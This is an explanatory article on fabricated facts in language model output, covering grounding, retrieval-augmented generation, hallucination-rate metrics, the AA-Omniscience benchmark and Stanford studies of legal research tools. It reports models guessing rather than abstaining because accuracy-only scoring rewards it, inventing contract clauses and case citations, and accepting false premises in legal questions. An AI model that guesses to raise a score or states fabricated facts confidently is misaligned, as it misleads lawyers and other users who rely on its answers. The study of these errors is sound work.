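# Fabricated numbers, legal claims and company facts in language model output: error rates and the effect of supplied documents

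## What counts as a fabricated fact, and where a model gets its facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one piece of text after another from patterns learned in training. The result usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement in this text a hallucination. In professional work, these errors tend to be in small, checkable items, such as a revenue figure the company never reported, a clause the contract lacks, or a court decision that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to give the model documents, such as case law, an annual report or the contract itself, and have it answer from them. How much that helps depends on where the model would otherwise have gotten its facts and on what counts as an error.

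### One question in three settings

Kestrel Pumps, an invented company, had revenue of €412.6 million in 2025 and depends on one supply contract, for steel castings. Clause 14.2 of that contract lets either side end it on 180 days' written notice. A user asks a chatbot for Kestrel's 2025 revenue and for the termination clause of its main supply contract.

In open generation, the model has no document or search tool, so everything it writes comes from training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many false statements to this stage, and OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the reason. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorized it can only guess. The revenue of a mid-sized pump maker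 is closer to the birthday than to the spelling. The contract is a worse case because it is private and was not in the training data. But the training data included a great many other contracts, so the model can easily write a realistic clause, such as a "clause 12.1" that allows termination on 90 days' notice.

The model could also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know or that the documents do not contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. A test that awards points only for right answers gives zero for both a blank and a mistake, so guessing can only help. Guessing someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, and over thousands of questions such guesses raise the score.

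With a search tool, the model sends out a query and reads the results. Kestrel's revenue is probably on a web page somewhere, though the page may give the 2024 figure or be about a different Kestrel. The contract is probably not on the web, so the search returns templates and law-firm articles about termination clauses. The model may take the 90 days from a template, present it as Kestrel's term and link to the template. This is called a misgrounded citation, meaning that the source is real but does not support the claim.

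In the third setting, the user attaches the annual report and the contract. Both answers are in these documents, so the model mainly has to find and copy them. It can still take revenue from the 2024 column, overlook a schedule that changes clause 14.2, or add a condition that most supply contracts have but this one lacks.

### False about the world, or missing from the source

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents something that exists neither in the source nor in the world. Kestrel's "clause 12.1" is a fabrication. Reporting 2024 revenue as 2025 revenue is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because the number is real and only the year is wrong.

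A statement can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. A statement is grounded if the given source supports it, and grounding means ensuring that the source supports each statement. Suppose Kestrel opened a plant in Brno in 2019, but neither document mentions it. A model that reported the opening would be making a true but ungrounded statement. If a typing error in the annual report turned Kestrel's 1,250 employees into 2,150, a model that repeated the figure would be making a false statement that is grounded in the report.

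| | Supported by the attached documents | Not supported by them |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Revenue was €412.6 million." | "Kestrel opened a plant in Brno in 2019." |
| False | "Kestrel has 2,150 employees." | "Either side may terminate on 90 days' notice." |

The Brno sentence is true but ungrounded. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives a similar case in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That detail may well be right, but it is absent from the reference text. A lawyer who has to trace every line of a memo to the client's file would want such a detail removed, or at least marked. The employee count is false but grounded, since the model copied it faithfully from the annual report, and grounding the answer in that report will not correct it.

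Researchers disagree about which of these to count. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it included unsupported details, even true ones. It is now used more loosely for anything factually wrong. The paper illustrates the disagreement with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge may count it as correct.

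Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, what counts as the truth, what part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a summary of an earnings article correctly gives a company's revenue as $2.1 billion but says it exceeded analysts' expectations, when in the article it missed them. That is a hallucination under any definition. Whether the Brno plant counts as one depends on the definition. If the two attached documents are the only truth, the claim about the plant is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule, but it is under the older summarization rule.

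In law, a definition of hallucination also has to cover citations, because lawyers expect them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, treat a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A response that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona* instead, a case about police questioning, it is a hallucination even though the statement is true. If it cites nothing, they call it incomplete, because it asserts nothing false. Their standard for grounding is also stricter than the one computer scientists usually use, since a response that faithfully repeats a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction counts as misgrounded.

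### Searching a document and reading it whole

When a collection of documents is too large to put in front of a model, most systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which first finds passages and then has the model answer from them. For Kestrel's contract it works roughly like this:

1. The software extracts the text and splits it into chunks, often a few paragraphs long.
2. It indexes the chunks. One index may record the words in each chunk, and another may hold an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
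3. The user's question arrives, and the system turns it into a search and ranks the chunks by how well they match.
4. It copies the best few chunks into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes its answer from those chunks, often with a citation to each.

Magesh and colleagues compare this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one, but the model sees only the passages that the search picked. If the split in step 1 separates clause 14.2 from the sentence that restricts it, the model may receive only half the rule. If the search in step 3 matches "termination" to a paragraph on terminating the warranty, the model receives the wrong rule, and it may repeat that rule or answer with what contracts usually contain. Magesh and colleagues note that passages that only look relevant can also make answers worse, and this is a particular hazard in law because two rules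 with almost the same wording may apply in different places or years.

The alternative is to give the model the whole document, so that no search can miss the clause. The document has to fit within the model's context length, the amount of text it can process at once, counted in tokens (pieces of words). The model also has to find the right line in the file by itself.

It is hard to tell from the outside which of the two a product is doing, and some do both. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a system for models with room for 128,000 tokens, roughly 200 pages. If the uploaded files total less than 110,000 tokens, the model gets all of them. Above that, the system divides 55,000 tokens evenly among the files, divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each, and leaves the rest to a search index. If Kestrel's annual report has 150,000 tokens and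 the contract, with its schedules, has 40,000, each gets 27,500 in the first round. The contract gets only about 5,100 more in the second, because much more of the annual report is left. Some 7,400 tokens of the contract are then reachable only by search. If the system fills from the front, as it does with a single long file, those tokens come from the end of the contract, where termination clauses and schedules tend to be.

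Those limits belong to older models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* announced a context window of up to 1 million tokens for developers. But ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, so some files will not fit. According to the same page, files saved to a project are treated differently from files attached to a chat, and images inside them may be dropped, so a revenue figure in a chart could be lost. Anthropic's Claude switches to RAG automatically when a project's files approach the context limit, according to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects*. A product from the software vendor Unique searches the selected files again for every question, according to Unique's *Upload & Chat*. A user who says they "gave the model the contract" may have used any of these methods.

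### Why published error rates cannot be ranked

Studies calculate hallucination rates with different denominators. Suppose someone asks a model ten questions about Kestrel. It abstains on two and answers eight. On the point asked, five of the answers are right and three are wrong. Each answer makes five factual claims, 40 in all. Each wrong answer contains one false claim. One of the right answers also contains a false claim, because it gives the revenue correctly but gets the finance director's name wrong. In total, four of the 40 claims are false.

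The first column of results below gives four common rates for these answers. In the second, the model also guesses at the two questions it had not answered, making five claims for each. One guess is entirely right, and the other is wrong because of a single false claim. In the third, the model abstains on those two questions as before but adds five more true claims to each of its eight answers.

| Rate | Original answers | Guesses instead of abstaining | Pads its answers |
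|---|---|---|---|
| Per claim: false claims out of all claims | 4 of 40, 10% | 5 of 50, 10% | 4 of 80, 5% |
| Per question: wrong answers out of all questions | 3 of 10, 30% | 4 of 10, 40% | 3 of 10, 30% |
| Per answer: answers with any error out of answers given | 4 of 8, 50% | 5 of 10, 50% | 4 of 8, 50% |
| Per question not answered correctly: wrong answers out of wrong answers plus abstentions | 3 of 5, 60% | 4 of 4, 100% | 3 of 5, 60% |

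The error rate for the same ten replies can range from 10% to 60%, depending on how it is calculated. Padding the replies with extra correct claims halves the error rate per claim, even though every error remains. Only two of the four rates reflect the guessing.

The last rate is the easiest to misread because it measures only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. A model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the last has a rate of 100%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, uses a version of this rate. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) points out a different problem with the rate per answer, which treats an answer with one error and an answer with ten as equally bad.

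The gap can be just as wide in real systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found hallucinations in 1.5% of one system's claims but 20.1% of its answers, which averaged about 18 claims each. The choice of unit can even reverse the ranking of two models. In a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5, the older model o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The *HalluHard* benchmark (2026) uses both units, counting errors per response for computer code and per claim elsewhere.

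Two studies that use the same denominator are still not comparable if they test models on different questions. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on conversations in which users had already flagged a factual error. This set was deliberately hard, and OpenAI notes that it does not represent ordinary use.

The measured error rate also depends on who or what grades the answers. People checking answers against the source overlook errors in long documents and disagree on borderline cases. Exact matching, in which a program checks whether the answer's words or figures appear in the source, rejects correct paraphrases and accepts a real figure attached to the wrong year. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, can pass a fluent falsehood or flag a sound statement. These mistakes can distort the rate severely. *Mitigating Hallucinations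 in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flagged instances, in which 284 were confirmed as true hallucinations, 235 were attributed to errors by the verifier, and 37 came from comparing an answer with the wrong version of a document.

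## Facts recalled from memory in six professional fields

In open generation, a model can use only what it retained from training. AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, measures how well models answer under this condition in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so it can distinguish a model that recalls many facts from one that abstains when it cannot recall the answer.

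### Hard questions with short answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from facts in authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. The developers also tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure the questions were difficult. The error rates therefore apply to questions that only an expert could answer, and everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

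One legal question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The answer is Faulkner County. A model that answers "Polk County" is wrong, although Polk is a real Arkansas county.

The models have no tools or documents. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. An LLM judge grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The judge grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If a model replies that it would need to check a source to be certain, the reply counts as not attempted.

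The judge's instructions are slightly inconsistent about figures. In one example, 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but in another, 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. Neither answer is counted as wrong, so the inconsistency should affect measured accuracy more than the number of wrong answers.

### Why a model that knows more can have a higher hallucination rate

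Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which version 1.1 of the test calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or that never answers. The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

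On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Out of 100 questions, then, it gets 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. The other nine are partially correct or unattempted. Of the 21 questions it does not answer correctly, it gets 12 wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

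Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means that when it doesn't answer correctly, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer. It answers fewer questions correctly than Fable. Its accuracy can be at most about 66%, given its hallucination rate and a net score no higher than 64, the third-best on the leaderboard.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns a correct answer. Suppose Fable learned the answer to one question that it had left blank. It would then have 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones out of the remaining 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% without any new mistakes. Its net score would rise from 67 to 68. Its score on the Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, would fall slightly. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in that index and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%,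 so the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the hallucination rate.

Leaving partial answers aside, Fable answers about 91 of 100 questions and gets 12 of them wrong, an error rate of about 13%. This rate is more useful to someone reading Fable's answers than the 57%, which covers only the questions Fable failed to answer correctly, because the reader cannot tell which questions those are.

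A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that Carbon, another Gemini 4 model, is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon shares the lowest rate with Argon. But the next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

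### Weighing missing answers against wrong ones

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Argon with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 1 of the test. The two models have almost the same index but different mixes of answers. The table gives results per 100 questions, with the wrong and remaining answers calculated from the published rates.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
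| Right | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | about 19 | about 7.5 |
| Partially correct or unattempted | about 18 | about 42.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 51% | 15% |
| Index | 43 | 42 |

Astra gives 13 more right answers than Argon but also 11 or 12 more wrong ones, so the two are nearly tied if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If the scoring deducted three points for a wrong answer instead of one, Astra's score would fall to about 6 and Argon's to about 28. Argon is probably the better choice for a lawyer who might paste the answer into a letter, but Astra may be more useful to a researcher who will check every answer anyway.

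Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, possibly because Argon withholds some answers that would have been right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this effect in a different model, GPT-5-mini, using the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. With no instructions about scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. With the same underlying knowledge, guessing produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

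Models have improved a great deal on AA-Omniscience since its launch. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%.

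The exact size of the improvement is unknown because scores on the two versions are not comparable. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that no longer separated the models and the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the LLM judge. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions do not explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 67. Comparing hallucination rates across versions is riskier. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, and the published figures do not separate the effect of the new questions from that of the new judge.

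### No public error rates for law or business

AA-Omniscience covers law and business, but Artificial Analysis does not publish how often models answer incorrectly in either field. Jackson and colleagues report only which model had the best index in each field at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

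The page for version 1.1 has a chart of net scores by field, but the scores are normalized so that the best model in each field is green and the worst is red. The best model in law could have a net score of 80 or 20. The chart therefore cannot show whether models make more mistakes about law than about business, or whether the best model is good enough for either field.

The 600 questions released with version 1 are too few to fill this gap. Split evenly, they would come to 100 per field, and an error rate measured on 100 questions has a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way. Jackson and colleagues warn that results by field from this sample are unreliable. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so even a published law score would be weak evidence of accuracy on, for example, Polish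 law. There is also no separate score for company revenues, which other studies test directly.

### Facts that appear only once in training

AA-Omniscience tests recall of names, dates, numbers and places, the kinds of facts that models are most likely to guess. Kalai and Vempala proposed an explanation for this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues extended in 2025 to cover questions and abstentions. The explanation concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later stages, called post-training, turn this predictor into a useful assistant.

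Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new. Here, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model can only guess these birthdays, and it does guess because the text it learned to imitate gives a date in such places. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It can still recall birthdays that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's.

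The formal version puts a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (the smallest number, if it varies), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things are true, just as a calibrated weather forecaster's chance of rain matches how often it rains. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. With *s* = 20%, *E* = 364 and 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18%, less δ. With one million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points, which makes the minimum much lower.

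The proof assumes that each fact is random, is independent of the others, and has one right answer that can be written only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the kinds of questions that appear in it. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where the text contains errors or a fact can be written in several ways. The assumption of randomness fits some professional facts better than others. The county of an Arkansas farm is close to random, but a company's revenue is usually near the previous year's, and notice periods in contracts tend to be round numbers of days. These patterns make a guess more likely to be right but a wrong guess harder to spot.

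Kalai and colleagues note that the limit applies only to models fresh from pretraining, which few people use. A program that stored a fixed list of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to anything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that would not matter to a user looking up a fact. The 4% rates of Argon and Carbon show that finished models can abstain on most questions they cannot answer correctly. The argument explains why models tend to guess after pretraining, but it does not set a minimum error rate for finished products.

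Invented references to books and articles, a prominent kind of hallucination, are a more awkward objection. Authors, publishers and other writers mention the same works repeatedly, so one-off references should be rare and models should seldom get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum, and that a neural network may simply be worse than a database at storing titles. That may be right, but then counting one-off facts does not explain some of the best-known fabrications. The argument is better supported for dates and similar details, and they cite a later empirical study that largely confirms the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

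### Why models still guess after post-training

Post-training teaches models to abstain to some extent. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know." They checked ten widely used benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

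On SimpleQA, scoring by accuracy alone ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini is less reliable. It got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong.

The same scoring, based on accuracy alone, can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers differed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%.

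Their remedy is to penalize mistakes and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model that is 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so it should answer only when it is more certain than that. AA-Omniscience applies only part of this remedy. Its index subtracts one point for a mistake, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Its instructions encourage abstention but do not state the penalty.

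The evidence that scoring causes models' errors is weaker than the evidence that it favors guesses. When Kalai and colleagues told the same four models that each error would lose the equivalent of three or nine points, the models abstained more often but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Better incentives help little when a model misjudges how much it knows. However, a sentence in the instructions may not undo months of training aimed at accuracy, and the experiment cannot rule this out because it changed only the instructions.

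Kalai and colleagues also concede in their blog post for OpenAI that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They propose an indirect influence, in which developers choose data, methods and models partly by test scores. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much guessing it produces. Users also rarely state how serious a mistake would be for them, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess too much in ordinary use.

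Giving models a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score on such tests when the search finds no clear answer. Models also still need recalled knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP," which in AI usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that does not know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

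## Legal questions with and without a database of case law

Artificial Analysis publishes no error rate for law, but two Stanford studies measured error rates for models from 2023 and 2024. The first tested what models could recall about court cases without any documents. The second tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. Much stronger models have since replaced all those tested, so the error rates are out of date. The pattern of errors is still informative, because the database removed some kinds of mistakes, left others in place and introduced a few new ones.

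### Questions built from court records

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 published cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts: the district courts, which hold trials, the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They spread the sample over years and places, so most of the cases are obscure. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 14 types of question about these cases, for a total of more than 800,000 queries.

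For nine of the 14 question types, the researchers took the right answers from existing tables of case data, which list details such as the author of each opinion. They reasoned that the models' training data probably included the opinions but not these tables. The hallucination rate for these types is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and abstentions do not count as hallucinations.

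The other five types of question, such as "What is the central holding of this case?" (the legal rule the decision establishes), have no table of right answers to check against. The researchers therefore asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its answers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two replies contradicted each other. If the model answers once that the court upheld a police search and once that it rejected the search, at least one answer must be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes this test, so the error rates for these types are minimums. They also come from only 100 cases per court level.

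### What GPT-4 knew about each court

GPT-4 had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the four models. The table gives its rates for seven types of question, as reported in the accepted manuscript of *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). For all but the last row, the prompt began with three sample questions and their answers.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
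| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Give a quotation from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The question behind the zero in the first row was easy. It included the case's citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series *U.S. Reports*, so the citation identified the court. For a district court case, the model had to pick the right one of 94 courts. The question about affirming or reversing has two possible answers, so random guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

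The easiest question was whether a case exists, which GPT-4 got wrong for 5% to 18% of cases. These rates can mislead because every case in the main test was real, and the models tended to say that invented cases existed too. Minimum error rates based on self-contradiction can also mislead. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself in only 8% of cases because it usually answered that the litigation ended there. The Supreme Court often sends a case back to a lower court for more proceedings.

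Abstentions probably explain the strangest results. When asked to quote a district court opinion, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 0.1% without sample answers and 74% with three of them. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 0% to 100%. Both models probably declined to quote without the sample answers and attempted a quotation once they had them, since neither is likely to have quoted thousands of obscure opinions correctly. The researchers report that abstentions were rare overall and that the sample answers made no substantial difference, but neither finding seems to hold for this question.

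The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on appeals cases, and worst on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, the three models other than Llama 2 made sharply fewer errors only on the most-cited tenth. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. These results broadly fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess at facts that appear rarely in training, since other texts discuss famous cases often. The argument does not easily explain why the models did worse on the D.C. Circuit than on any other appeals court, since lawyers generally regard it as the most influential.

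Many wrong guesses were biased toward well-known names. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a famous 19th-century justice, as the author of Supreme Court opinions far more often than the number he wrote would justify.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People who are new to a legal subject often build a mistake into their question. To test how models respond to such mistakes, Dahl and colleagues asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, compared with 34% and 41% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but it often rejected the premise by denying that a real case or justice existed, which the researchers scored as a success.

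All four models were also overconfident. The researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten more times and checking how often the model repeated its original answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than PaLM 2 but was more overconfident. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for people without a lawyer, who tend to have cases in lower courts and are more likely to start from a false premise.

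### Three versions of the headline figure

The study's overall result has been published as three different ranges. The first announcement, *Hallucinating Law* (2024) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gave 69% to 88% and covered only GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The range to use is the journal version's 58% to 88%, which is wider because that version added GPT-4, whose rate was 58%. Magesh and colleagues later cited the study as finding 58% to 82%, without explaining why the upper limit was lower.

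The quoted ranges average over very different tasks. GPT-4's rates ran from 0% to 96% depending on the task, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different overall rate. The sample also contains far more obscure cases than a lawyer would normally ask about. So although the 58% is a fair measure of how little GPT-4 had retained about an average published case, it is a poor estimate of how often its answers misled lawyers in practice.

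### Three research tools and GPT-4

Dahl and colleagues expected that connecting a model to a legal database would soon solve, or at least mask, errors on questions that a lookup can answer. By then, the two companies that dominate American legal research were already selling such systems. LexisNexis offered Lexis+ AI, promising "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters offered Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use RAG. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw search court decisions, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and other materials written by Thomson Reuters lawyers.

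Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to these tools and to GPT-4, which had no database. They preregistered the questions, meaning that they filed them publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions fall into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including bar exam problems, definitions of legal doctrines and questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another.
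- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, such as points on which the appeals courts disagree, known as circuit splits.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asks for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.
- 30 factual questions about the author, year or citation of a case.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or cited nothing, and as accurate otherwise. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement hardly mattered to the question, and so did a case citation with the year off by one. But a correct answer to only part of the question passed. A fourth evaluator, who had not seen the first grades, rechecked 48 answers and agreed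 on 85% of them.

The table gives the number of answers of each kind. The last column shows the share of hallucinated answers after removing the incomplete ones.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
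| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated 34 times, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low because it left most questions without a usable answer. Its full answers were almost as likely to be hallucinated as GPT-4's.

The gap between GPT-4 and the legal tools does not measure the effect of the database alone. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary," which probably led it to guess more. Westlaw's tool appears to run on a version of GPT-4, but the companies disclose little about their systems. A fair comparison would use the same model and instructions with and without the database.

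### Which errors the database removed

Magesh and colleagues also published counts for each type of question. The table groups some types together and shows the number of hallucinated answers.

| Type of question | Asked | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, citation or year of a case | 30 | 17 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| How one Supreme Court case treated another | 20 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
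| Circuit splits | 19 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Recent changes in the law | 11 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Local court rules | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Definitions of legal doctrines | 20 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Bar exam problems | 20 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Issues decided by the Supreme Court, 2000–2019 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Well-established rules | 20 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| False premises | 22 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These groups are small, so a difference of two or three answers means little. Still, the largest reductions are for details that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the author of an old opinion, a district court's local rules or a recent change in the law. This is consistent with the documents supplying facts that training did not.

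Hallucinations fell partly because the legal research tools gave more incomplete answers. On the 30 questions about authors, citations and years, Westlaw hallucinated 5 times, gave 23 incomplete answers and got only 2 right. GPT-4 hallucinated 17 times and got 9 right. Lexis+ AI did better than both, with 15 accurate answers, 14 incomplete ones and 1 hallucination.

The database helped little or did harm on questions about familiar law. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of the 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use, while Westlaw hallucinated on nine. Westlaw also hallucinated twice as often as GPT-4 on issues the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019. These decisions are prominent, so GPT-4's training data probably included a good deal about them.

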